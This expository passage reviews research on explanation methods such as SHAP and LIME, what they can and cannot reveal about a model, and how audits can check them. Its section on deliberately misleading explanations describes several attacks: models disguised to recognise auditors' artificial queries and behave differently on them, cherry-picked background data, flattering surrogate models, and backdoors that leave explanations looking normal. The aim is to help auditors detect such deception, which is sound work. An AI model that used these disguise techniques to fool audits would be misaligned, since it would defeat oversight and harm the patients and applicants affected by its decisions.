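Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained models behave better than the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether increases gave a higher average output than decreases, and whether the output varied unusually strongly. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions, using 40 thresholds. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in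 almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method's performance was close to guessing on images.

The image results are less relevant to heatmaps made of large regions, because the experiments concerned single pixels. LIME's better results on tabular data may not apply to its usual software, because Bilodeau and colleagues drew samples from a narrow region around each case, while the software's default for tabular data gives substantial weight to distant samples. The SHAP results on tabular data are harder to dismiss, because they come from ordinary networks and concern a question that people often use SHAP to answer.

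### Querying the model about the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. The gradient is enough to predict the effect of a small enough change in one input, and a customer without access to the network can estimate the gradient from two nearby queries. For larger changes, the customer can try several values across the range of interest.

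The number of queries needed to detect an effect depends on how abruptly the model's output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark may appear, and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For one pixel changing in one direction, under the same limit on the rate of change, five evenly spaced queries always detect such an effect.

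A customer usually doesn't know the limit on the slope, and an ensemble of decision trees has none, because its score can jump between two almost identical values. But if a single input is recorded to a fixed precision, the customer can often try every value. If a hospital records lactate in steps of 0.1 mmol/L, the range from 0.5 to 20.0 contains 196 values. Querying the model at each one shows exactly how the score depends on lactate for one patient, including any jumps.

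Checking the portable X-ray takes only one extra query per patient, and eight queries describe the entire ward-alarm model. With 30 yes/no inputs, testing whether P ever matters would take more than a billion queries. A regulator would have to test a sample of patients instead, which might miss a rare combination of inputs but would at least address the regulator's question.

### Whether an explanation narrows down the possible models

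Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an explanation answers a particular question about a model. Günther and colleagues ask whether it provides any substantial information about the model at all. They begin with a set F of models that the black box might be, such as all decision trees or all smooth functions. The prediction f(x) rules out every model that gives the case a different score. The explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation:

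F_predict = {g in F : g(x) = f(x)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x as f}

An explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the function in the set that best fits the labels, and averages the fit over many repetitions. If F_explain fits random labels as well as F_predict did, the explanation hasn't made the model's behaviour on other cases any more predictable.

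The definition excludes explanations that would pass many other tests. "The alarm sounded because the score was 0.80" is faithful and stable, but it rules out no models that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. An explanation can also rule out a few models and still be uninformative. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because the tree's score is constant between splits. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out trees with a split exactly at the patient's values, but the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

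Counting unknown scores shows roughly why we can infer so little from explanations of complex models. A model with three yes/no inputs is a list of eight scores, one for each combination of inputs. The prediction gives one score, and the three Shapley values, computed against an all-zero background, add three equations. That leaves four scores free to vary. With 30 inputs, the list has more than a billion scores, and the explanation adds only 30 equations.

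Günther and colleagues prove the following results for the four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with small slopes and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees in general | Shallow decision trees |
| Anchor | Decision trees in general | Shallow decision trees |
| Counterfactual | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with a limit on the slope |

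If a model is exactly linear, its score and gradient at one patient determine it completely. Adding tiny, steep ripples to the model barely changes its predictions, but the gradient at any one patient then mostly reflects the nearest ripple and doesn't indicate the overall trend. A limit on slope and curvature rules out such ripples, so the gradient becomes informative again.

A developer can supply the missing information by disclosing a property of the model, such as the depth of a tree, or by attesting that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. For example, a ward-alarm developer could state that removing the portable X-ray lowers the score by 0.40 for every patient with high lactate. Four queries are enough to verify this. For a larger model, such statements are hard to check if the recipient distrusts the developer (see the section on misleading explanations).

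Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" without such additions, which is too strong for someone with a narrow question. Their measure concerns behaviour on randomly drawn cases, so with continuous inputs, learning the output for one more case does not change the measure. But an incident investigator may need exactly that output. If a counterfactual correctly shows that the model would have raised an alarm for the missed patient had an X-ray been on record, it answers the investigator's question about that patient, but it doesn't support a general claim about other patients.

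### Relevance and contribution

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values on logical grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They start from the smallest sets of input values that guarantee an output regardless of the other inputs. Such a set is an anchor with no exceptions and no unnecessary conditions. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

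An example from their later paper shows that an irrelevant input can have the largest Shapley value. To make it concrete, suppose a machine has three sensors and a warning light that comes on when the machine is armed and exactly one sensor reports a fault. The machine is armed, all three sensors report normal, and the light is off. The three normal readings together guarantee that the light is off, and no smaller set does. Whether the machine is armed is irrelevant, because with these readings the light would be off either way.

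When the background is all 16 combinations of the four inputs, weighted equally, each sensor has a Shapley value of −0.12 and "armed" has +0.17, so "armed", the irrelevant input, ranks first by size. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that examples like this exist for any number of yes/no inputs from four up. They disclose that NeurIPS did not accept the paper in 2023.

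The value of +0.17 is nevertheless correct as a measure of average effect. The light is on in 19% of the 16 combinations and in 38% of those with the machine armed, so arming the machine makes a warning more likely in general. The Shapley value averages this effect over situations in which some sensors report faults, whereas relevance depends on whether the input is needed to guarantee the output in this particular case. P's value of 0.05 for the ward patient with normal lactate arose in the same way.

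Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge the objection that some explanation methods aim to rank inputs by importance, not to select sufficient sets. They respond that people commonly understand Shapley values as measuring influence on a prediction, so a nonzero value for an input with no role in that prediction will mislead them. This is a fair criticism of how people present the values, because an operator told that "armed" was the main reason there was no warning would examine the wrong input.

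It is less clear how often this happens. Their proof shows that at least 249 of the 65,536 possible functions of four yes/no inputs have an irrelevant input with a nonzero Shapley value. They describe such lower bounds as fairly loose, so the true share may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that the problem is common. The earlier paper, which used a computer to search functions of three and four inputs, calls these pitfalls "not at all uncommon". It also shows that the assumption of correct computation is hard to meet. On 3,200 cases from six datasets, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 113.

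In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the value function that SHAP uses, not Shapley's way of dividing the total. The value function averages the model's scores, which lets opposite effects cancel. In one of their examples, a model has two yes/no inputs and scores 1 whenever the first is 1. When the first is 0, it scores −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. If both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the score, but its Shapley value is exactly 0 and the second input's is 0.25.

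They propose a corrected score with a different value function, and contrast SHAP's averages with the function that Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 to measure voting power. In a vote, a coalition is worth 1 if it can win and 0 if it can't. In a model, a set of inputs is likewise worth 1 if it guarantees the output. Each sensor then gets 1/3 and "armed" gets 0. For the missed ward patient, the absence of a portable X-ray is enough to guarantee that no alarm sounds, so P gets 1 and the other inputs get 0, which is what an investigator needs to know. The 2026 paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, whose small decision trees appeared earlier, continues this attempt to make attribution rigorous.

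Scores of this kind don't measure how far an input moves the model's output, and calculating them exactly requires confirming that no possible combination of the other inputs changes the output. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete even for some restricted types of model, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. A score that is zero only for irrelevant inputs would reveal whether an input is relevant, so it can't be easy to compute exactly either. The 2025 paper therefore offers an estimate, and someone with only query access to a large model can't treat an estimated zero as proof of irrelevance.

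### Correlated inputs and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, that is, strongly correlated. The three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and the title page names no journal or conference. The paper clearly misstates earlier work when it says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about methods like it.

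In this claim, a ranking is faithful if it matches the order of the attributions in a given model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce. This differs from the stability tested in the previous section, which concerns a single model.

With these definitions, the proof takes four lines. Suppose one trained model gives L a larger attribution than P, and another gives P a larger attribution than L. A complete ranking must put either L or P first. If it is also stable, it must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that real training procedures produce models with opposite rankings.

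Caraker and colleagues' argument that correlation makes opposite rankings inevitable is weaker. They assume a training procedure that treats correlated inputs alike, and conclude that each input is equally likely to come first. That follows only if the inputs also have the same relation to the outcome. If lactate determines the outcome and breathing rate is only correlated with lactate, a procedure that treats both inputs alike can still rank lactate first every time. They list some exceptions themselves, including a procedure that always produces the same model.

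The paper's numerical predictions need further assumptions, such as that an input's attribution is proportional to how often the trees split on it. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that boosted trees will split on the favoured input 5.26 times as often as on the other. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with one split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. The paper describes the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

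Caraker and colleagues report that retraining changed feature rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. A hospital should therefore not assume that an explanation of one version of a model applies to the next. But the theorem doesn't rule out explaining the version in use. On the ward where L always equals P, one retrained model may rely on lactate and another on the X-ray, and each can be correctly explained on its own.

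As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes the training procedure. If half the models rely on lactate and half on the X-ray, the two inputs will tie, although the model on the ward may rely entirely on the X-ray. The averaged ranking is therefore unsuitable for a safety decision about that model.

### Inferences that hold

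The theorems of Bilodeau and Günther concern what a reader can infer without knowing much about the model. Knowing its form can make the same numbers far more useful. The first version of the Epic sepsis model, for example, was a weighted sum on the log-odds scale. For such a model, the marginal Shapley value of an input on that scale is

φ_j = w_j × (patient's value − background average)

An analyst who knew the model's form but not its weights could recover each weight w_j by dividing that input's Shapley value by the bracket, provided the bracket isn't zero. The weight then gives the effect of any change in that input. Likewise, someone who knew that the alarm model was additive could correctly infer from P's Shapley value of 0.20 that removing the X-ray would lower the score by 0.20.

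If an input's exact marginal Shapley value is not zero, the model must use that input for at least some combinations of values, whatever the model's form. This follows from the dummy axiom, which gives an unused input a value of exactly zero. P's 0.05 therefore proves that the model uses the X-ray, even though the X-ray doesn't affect the output for that patient with normal lactate. If the value is an estimate, the analyst must first rule out sampling error. Conditional Shapley values don't support this inference because they can be nonzero for unused inputs.

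A model may rely on a feature even when its attribution is zero. The background may have masked the effect, as it did when the background patient also had a portable X-ray, or effects in opposite directions may have cancelled. A nonzero attribution can therefore support the claim that a model relies on staff concern, but showing that it doesn't requires querying the model directly on patients for whom P could matter.

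## Deliberately misleading explanations and how far audits detect them

Querying a model directly shows how it handles real cases only if it handles the auditor's queries the same way. A provider can deceive auditors by making the model respond differently to their queries, or by leaving the model unchanged and biasing the explanation. Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair or unsafe model look acceptable. In most fairwashing experiments, researchers hide a model's use of race or gender, but the same techniques could hide the ward-alarm model's use of the portable X-ray (P).

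The warning signs depend on what the dishonest party controls, which may be the model, the background data, the explanation tool or the input.

### Models that treat test queries differently

LIME and SHAP send a model artificial records, many of which look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can be built to exploit this by treating artificial records differently. They began with three classifiers, each based on a single sensitive feature. Race determined the predictions of reoffending for 6,172 criminal defendants in COMPAS and of violent crime for 1,994 American communities in Communities and Crime. Gender determined which loan applicants in German Credit were classified as good customers. They then disguised each classifier so that it kept these decisions for records that looked real and used a harmless decoy feature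 to decide the rest.

The table shows how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first in the explanations, and how often the disguised classifier made the same prediction as the original on real records held back for testing.

| Dataset | Lost first place, LIME | Lost first place, SHAP | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
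| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, disguising the model changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and for the decoy feature from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool. On Communities and Crime, the disguised classifier's predictions differed from the original's on a quarter of the real records because it misclassified those records as test queries. It probably misclassified more than a quarter, since the decoy's prediction would sometimes have matched the original's by chance. With two decoys instead of one, race lost first place in only 67% of SHAP explanations on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues explain this by the efficiency axiom, which spreads the attributions over several features when no single feature explains the output.

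Changing the explainer's settings did not prevent the deception. On COMPAS, classifiers built to fool LIME did so equally well at kernel widths from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features. Those built to fool SHAP assumed a background of 10 cluster centres, but they were equally effective with 5 or 15 and more effective with an all-zero background. Switching to a different explainer helped more, as classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although those built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME to varying degrees.

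Such a disguise would not work with only the ward-alarm model's three inputs, because the query that exposes the fault (high lactate, fast breathing, no X-ray) is identical to the record of a patient who needs the alarm. A program that sounded the alarm for the auditor's query would also sound it for the patient. But a real hospital record has many more columns. If an auditor changes the X-ray entry to "no" and leaves the radiologist's report in place, the program can tell from the contradiction that the record is artificial. It could then sound the alarm for the auditor and stay silent for real patients.

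The auditor should therefore include real records that the vendor has never seen and send them through the same channel as routine cases. The auditor can also compare the explanations with the model's decisions on real records. In the LIME experiments, the disguised classifiers' decisions on real records still split perfectly by race or gender, so counting decisions by group would contradict the explanations. For the ward alarm, the auditor would count the alarms among real patients with high lactate and no X-ray.

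Someone who controls only how scores are reported can also make SHAP's explanations misleading. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) changed which person received which score without changing the model or the overall set of scores. With a logistic regression on 520 diabetes records, SHAP's value for gender fell to almost zero. The gap between the sexes in positive prediction rates also shrank, from 0.47 to −0.01 in the most favourable setting.

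In that same setting, however, the manipulation also moved a measure that compares error rates between the sexes from 0.03 to −0.26, so an auditor who checked several measures would have had reason to investigate. On German Credit, several settings widened the gap in positive predictions, which doesn't support Khan and Khan's claim that the method consistently moves fairness measures towards their ideal values. An auditor can test for this kind of tampering by submitting a record on its own and again in a batch. The two scores should match each other and the score logged at the model itself.

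### Background data chosen to hide a feature

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's model gives men higher scores than women on average. The company replies that other features explain the gap. The auditor can test this with SHAP by explaining the women's scores against a background of men and averaging the results:

Φ_j = average of φ_j(f, x, z) over women x and men z

Here φ_j(f, x, z) is the Shapley value of feature j for person x against background person z. The averages Φ_j add up to the gap between the two groups' mean scores. A large Φ_j for gender would show that the model uses gender directly.

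Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied what happens when an audited company, citing privacy, supplies only samples of its records. The company can choose background records that make gender look unimportant. Doing so reduced the size of the sensitive feature's attribution by up to 90%. On the Adult Income dataset, gender went from the most negative attribution to sixth place. The model stays the same, and an auditor who reruns SHAP on the supplied records will reproduce the misleading values. A small sample doesn't look suspicious, because the SHAP library draws 100 records from any larger background.

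The auditor in this scenario already has the model's scores for everyone and uses two statistical tests to check whether the sample's scores are typical. The company knows the tests and chooses a sample that is likely to pass them.

The ward-alarm model shows why comparing scores is a weak check. A patient with all inputs at 0 and a patient with only a portable X-ray both score 0.10. In an explanation of the patient with L = B = P = 1, the Shapley value of P is 0.20 if the first patient is the background and 0 if the second is. If half of the patients with normal lactate and normal breathing have had an X-ray, a fair sample of them gives P an average value of 0.10, while a sample of only those with an X-ray gives P a value of 0. Every patient in both samples scores 0.10, so no test on the scores could detect the difference.

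The auditor should compare the features as well, starting with the suspected one. If 50% of the ward's patients have had a portable X-ray but 95% of the background sample have, the sample cannot support a claim about P. Letting the auditor choose the background is safer still. The company could deposit its full dataset first, and the auditor could then pick record numbers at random.

### Explanation tools that return a flattering answer

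A provider that controls the explanation tool can offer a readable copy of the model that is fairer than the model itself. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how closely such copies can match the original. They trained neural networks and three kinds of tree ensemble on four datasets, then imitated them with simple models that had to satisfy a fairness limit.

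On Adult Income, the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000 differed by 16 to 17 percentage points between men and women. A fairwashed logistic regression could cut such a gap by more than half and still agree with the black box on over 92% of people. The corresponding figures were over 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit default and 81% for COMPAS. The fairwashed models agreed with the black box only slightly less often than copies of the same type trained without the fairness limit.

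An auditor therefore cannot identify a misleading copy by how often it agrees with the black box, or by how that agreement changes. Aïvodji and colleagues tried two checks that might have exposed such copies. When they tested the copies on people whom the provider had not used to prepare them, agreement hardly fell. They also compared the copies with other black boxes, as if the provider had updated its model. In one case on the Adult Income dataset, a copy that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people agreed with three other models on 93% to 95%.

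A better check is to measure how much choice the provider had among copies that agree closely with the black box. The auditor searches those copies for the one that looks fairest. If even that copy is about as unfair as the black box, a high-agreement copy can't hide much of the unfairness. If the copies range from fair to unfair, the provider's copy is little evidence that the black box is fair. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS.

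The range was also wide in the earlier hospital example, where a copy that used only lactate agreed with the model on 99% of patients and one that also required an X-ray agreed on all of them. The patients to query the real model about are those on whom two such copies disagree.

A provider can mislead people just by choosing which counterfactuals to show. The provider of the ward alarm, for example, could always give the change to normal lactate, which is true but hides the reliance on P. A provider could also choose cases with no support in real data. Most counterfactual methods can generate such cases, according to work by Thibault Laugel and colleagues that Aïvodji and colleagues cite.

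*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proposes two checks on a counterfactual from a provider that may be lying. The auditor first submits it to the model to confirm that the output changes, then searches for a closer case that also changes the output. Finding one refutes the provider's claim to have returned the closest case, but proving that none exists can be computationally hard. The lactate counterfactual would pass both checks because removing the X-ray is an equally small change, so the auditor still has to change P alone.

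### Inputs altered to change the explanation

Someone who controls only the input, such as a person who submits a scan, can make small changes to it that alter the explanation but not the prediction. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes an image that is still classified as a dog after an invisible change, although its heatmap looks completely different. Early attacks targeted gradient methods and required access to the network, but later ones work without that access.

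An explanation may have been manipulated if it changes greatly after a tiny change to the input that hardly affects the model's output. An auditor can check for this by adding slight random noise to the input and generating a new explanation. LIME's ranges can cause similar jumps without any manipulation (see the section on testing), so a jump doesn't prove tampering, but it is a reason to run more queries.

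Backdoor attacks are harder to spot. Someone tampers with the training data so that a particular pattern in the input triggers unusual behaviour. The survey includes a version in which the pattern changes the prediction but the explanation still looks normal. Adding noise to the input may not reveal this, because the explanation doesn't change abruptly. Occlusion should reveal it if a patch covers the whole pattern, since the prediction should then return to normal.

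### Defences and the adversaries they faced

A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the dishonest party adapts the attack to evade it. Of the defences in this section, only the statistical tests on background samples were tried against an adversary that knew about them, and the adversary evaded them.

One approach is to make the explainer's queries more realistic, so that a model can't recognise them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe three such methods:

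- Neighborhood SHAP takes its background from records similar to the case. It is unclear whether its values keep the usual properties of SHAP.
- CLIME restricts LIME's samples with rules written by experts, and requires discrete data.
- EMaP changes a case along directions chosen to keep it close to the real data.

All three reduced the effect of the disguise that Slack and colleagues had published. Carmichael and Scheirer mention no tests against a disguise designed for the new queries. Like restricted shuffling, realistic queries can't reveal the fault on the ward where L always equals P, even in a model with no disguise.

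Carmichael and Scheirer's defence checks the model's answers for consistency. The auditor collects real records and notes the model's decision on each. For every query from the explainer, a program compares the model's answer with its decisions on the most similar real records. It flags an answer that is more unusual than nearly all the answers on real records. If the program flags the explainer's queries much more often than real records, the model may be treating those queries differently. The check detected the published disguise with both LIME and SHAP, and a companion procedure recovered the hidden features. The test assumes that the adversary doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place, so the result doesn't show how the check would perform against a provider that had prepared for it.

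The check can also flag a model that has not been manipulated. Suppose nearly all the severely ill patients in the reference records have had portable X-rays. If the ward-alarm model raises no alarm for a severely ill patient who has not had one, that output will look abnormal, because the patient's closest matches will mostly have triggered the alarm. An auditor who discarded the output as manipulated would lose the evidence of the model's fault, so flagged outputs need to be investigated whatever their cause.

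Combining explainers may help because a disguise that fools one may not fool another. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value and tested the product on COMPAS. They varied how well the disguised model could recognise artificial queries, measured by the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model misses few artificial queries and mistakes few real ones for artificial. The combination's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. They used disguises built against LIME and SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair test would need one built against the combination.

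Multiplying the two methods' scores is a poor way to combine them, because an adversary can hide a feature by driving just one of its scores to zero. For the ward-alarm patient, LIME with equal weights gives P a score of 0.20 and SHAP with the portable-X-ray background gives it 0, so the product is 0. Chauhan and colleagues justify the product partly by stating that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and two negative values would multiply to a positive one. Printing both explanations side by side would at least show the disagreement.

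Averaging explanations avoids the problem with zeros. In an example from Baniecki and Biecek, an attacker altered an image to manipulate the explanation from one gradient method. The average of the explanations from three other methods changed much less, but the attacker had targeted only the first method.

Fixing the background data in advance prevents a provider from choosing a convenient sample after seeing the results. It doesn't protect against a disguised model, and the all-zero background in the COMPAS experiments even helped the disguise. An audit plan could therefore specify how the auditor will draw the background data but keep the records themselves secret until the audit. For example, it could require that half the patients have had no portable X-ray.

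### Auditing explanations without choosing the queries

Customers or patients who distrust a provider might pool their decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases this would take. They treat a local explanation as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region around case x and g_x is a simple rule that should match the model f inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains every case that meets the anchor's conditions, and g_x gives the same answer for all of them. Shapley values don't fit this form because they come with neither a region nor a rule for predicting the output.

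The local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which the simple rule is wrong:

L(x) = Pr[g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x]

The auditor chooses a limit γ, such as 0.1, and tries to estimate what share of explanations have a local loss of γ or more. The auditor receives n random cases with their decisions and explanations, and can't submit others. To judge an explanation, the auditor therefore needs other cases among the n that fall in the region it covers. Locality, written λ, is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region the explainer uses. A low λ means that some explanations apply to very few cases.

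Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required number of cases grows roughly as 1/λ. If ε is the auditor's error tolerance, and the auditor has fewer than about

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, then for some model and explainer the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. This holds even if every explanation is a simple box with a single answer. In the other direction, they describe an audit that succeeds with about

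1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the limit γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share. If γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1 and every region holds at least half the cases, this comes to about 20,000 cases.

The region an explanation covers shrinks very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a model uses 30 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and an explanation covers half the range of each. The region then holds (1/2)³⁰ of all cases, or about one in 1.07 billion. With the same tolerances, the successful audit would need more than 10 trillion cases.

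Pooling records doesn't solve the problem. If a million patients shared their records, and each had an explanation with a region of this size, another patient would fall inside someone's region only about 930 times in total. On average, fewer than one region would contain two other patients. A single contradiction could show that an explanation is imperfect, but not whether it is wrong for 1% or 50% of the cases it covers.

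An explainer can't always enlarge the region an explanation covers and keep the explanation accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation within a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of all cases. In 30 dimensions, that is about one case in 69 trillion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider images the worst practical case and regard anchors for small tables as auditable. For example, the ward rule "no portable X-ray, so no alarm" covers half the patients, so a few dozen records would test it well.

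Passing this kind of audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. An explanation can match the model throughout its region and still direct attention away from the fault. For example, the rule "normal lactate, so no alarm" has a local loss of zero but does not mention the X-ray.

### Auditing with more access

An auditor who can choose the queries can test cases from a region directly instead of waiting for them to arise. By a standard bound that Yadav and colleagues use to check anchors, 738 random cases from the region are enough to estimate the local loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But those cases have to follow the real distribution inside the region, and a disguised model may detect cases that the auditor invents. Real records avoid this risk but are scarce in small regions, so an audit that relies only on the model's answers has to balance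 the risk of detection against the shortage of records.

Yadav and colleagues also studied how much explanations help an auditor check whether changing one feature alone can change the decision. The auditor can test this without explanations by submitting random pairs of records that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes in a share ε of all such pairs, about (1/ε) log(1/δ) random pairs are enough to find such a change with probability 1 − δ. When ε is 1%, 299 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. For the ward alarm, changing P changes the decision in two of the four possible pairs, so an auditor who tests five random pairs finds the effect 97% of the time.

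| Model and explanation | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any model, no explanation | about (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear classifier, closest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear classifier, anchors | about d log(2c/ε), for d features and a constant c |
| Decision tree, path to the answer | about the number of nodes |

The single query works because the closest counterfactual for a linear classifier changes every feature in proportion to its weight. If the inputs to the additive alarm model, 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.10B + 0.20P, could take any value, the patient with L = B = P = 1 would reach the closest point on the alarm threshold by lowering L by 0.57, B by 0.14 and P by 0.29. The change in P shows that the model uses it, since P would have stayed at 1 if its weight were zero. This inference fails for yes/no inputs, for other distance measures and for models that aren't linear.

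Anchors don't reduce the number of queries an audit needs in the worst case, but typical anchors on Adult Income more than halved it. Paths through decision trees also did much better than the worst case. Auditing a 552-node tree on Adult Income took an average of 9 queries, compared with 299 for random testing. On credit data, auditing a 1,030-node tree took 54 queries instead of 905.

All these savings depend on the provider being truthful. If the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party should hold the real model and answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to verify the explanations too, which can take more queries than the explanations save. Checking an anchor's claimed precision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence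 takes up to about 18,400 samples by the same bound. Testing the 299 random pairs takes fewer queries and requires no explanations.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, such as its full specification or even its training data. An auditor who has a copy of the model can run it without the provider seeing the queries, and can look for a component that separates artificial records from real ones. But the copy has to be the version in use, and a disguise spread through a network's weights may be hard to find. Whether a regulator can demand such access is a legal question (see the section on evidence and regulation).

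In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, partly because observational data can't show whether it is fair without causal assumptions. But an auditor who can query the model can also change its inputs, and can test every possible input if the model is small. Their warning against certification is justified for large models and dishonest providers.

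Cryptography offers a way to check some of the provider's work without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct while keeping its private inputs secret. *ExpProof* (2025) applies this to LIME:

1. The provider publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a random number. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it.
2. The model's architecture and LIME's settings, including the kernel and the penalty, are public.
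3. For each case, the provider runs the model, generates LIME's samples from the committed random number, runs the model on them and fits the surrogate.
4. The provider returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model and the stated procedure.

The proof uses a second calculation to show that the surrogate is within a fixed distance of the best possible one, without repeating the whole fit.

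A provider bound by *ExpProof* can't invent an explanation, rerun LIME with new random seeds until it gives a convenient one, or explain one model while deciding with another. But the proof covers only the calculation, so the provider can give a valid proof of a misleading explanation if the committed model treats LIME's artificial samples differently from real records. The public settings may also be unsuitable. For example, the kernel may be so wide that LIME understates the effect of P for the patient.

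### The confidentiality cost of explanations

An explanation that lets an auditor learn a model's weights from one query also lets a competitor learn them. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies that used explanations to copy a model, to find out whether a person's record was in its training data, or to reconstruct private information. In one, an attacker needed only 10 queries that returned gradients to copy an image classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. In another, an attacker used counterfactuals and 1,000 queries to build a copy that matched about 93% of a model's predictions on the Adult Income dataset. LIME and SHAP helped attackers copy several simple models of tabular data, but explanations of individual pixels didn't help them copy image models.

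An explanation of one patient's score can also reveal the patient's data. With all eight kinds of ward patient as the background, the Shapley value of fast breathing (B) is 0.05 for every patient who has it and −0.05 for every patient who doesn't. Anyone who knows the model can therefore tell from this number alone whether the patient was breathing fast. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks of this kind on shared, leaked or stolen explanation reports. A hospital should therefore protect an explanation as carefully as the patient record it is based on.

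Withholding explanations gives only partial protection, because an attacker who can query the model can compute LIME or SHAP values without the provider's help. Adding noise to the explanations doesn't reliably prevent copying either. In one study in the review, slightly perturbing them changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Query limits slow copying but don't protect a report that has already leaked. They also restrict honest auditors, who may need hundreds of queries to test one claim about one feature, so a provider that sets limits should give auditors a separate allowance.

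## What explanations do to the decisions of doctors and operators

Even a faithful explanation from an honest provider may not help the nurse who reads it. The nurse already has the alarm, so the explanation is useful only if it leads to better decisions than the alarm alone would, especially when the model is wrong. Many studies instead measure whether people trust the model more or like the explanation, which doesn't show whether their decisions improve.

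### How researchers measure reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a model, from reliance, which is the model's influence on what someone does. They classify each decision by whether the person or the model was closer to the truth:

- Appropriate reliance means relying on the model when it is better, or not relying on it when it is worse.
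- Over-reliance means relying on the model when it is worse.
- Under-reliance means not relying on the model when it is better.

Nurses under-rely on the model if they dismiss a correct ward alarm, and over-rely on it if they take the lack of an alarm to mean that the patient with high lactate, fast breathing and no portable X-ray is stable.

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure its influence as the weight of advice:

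weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

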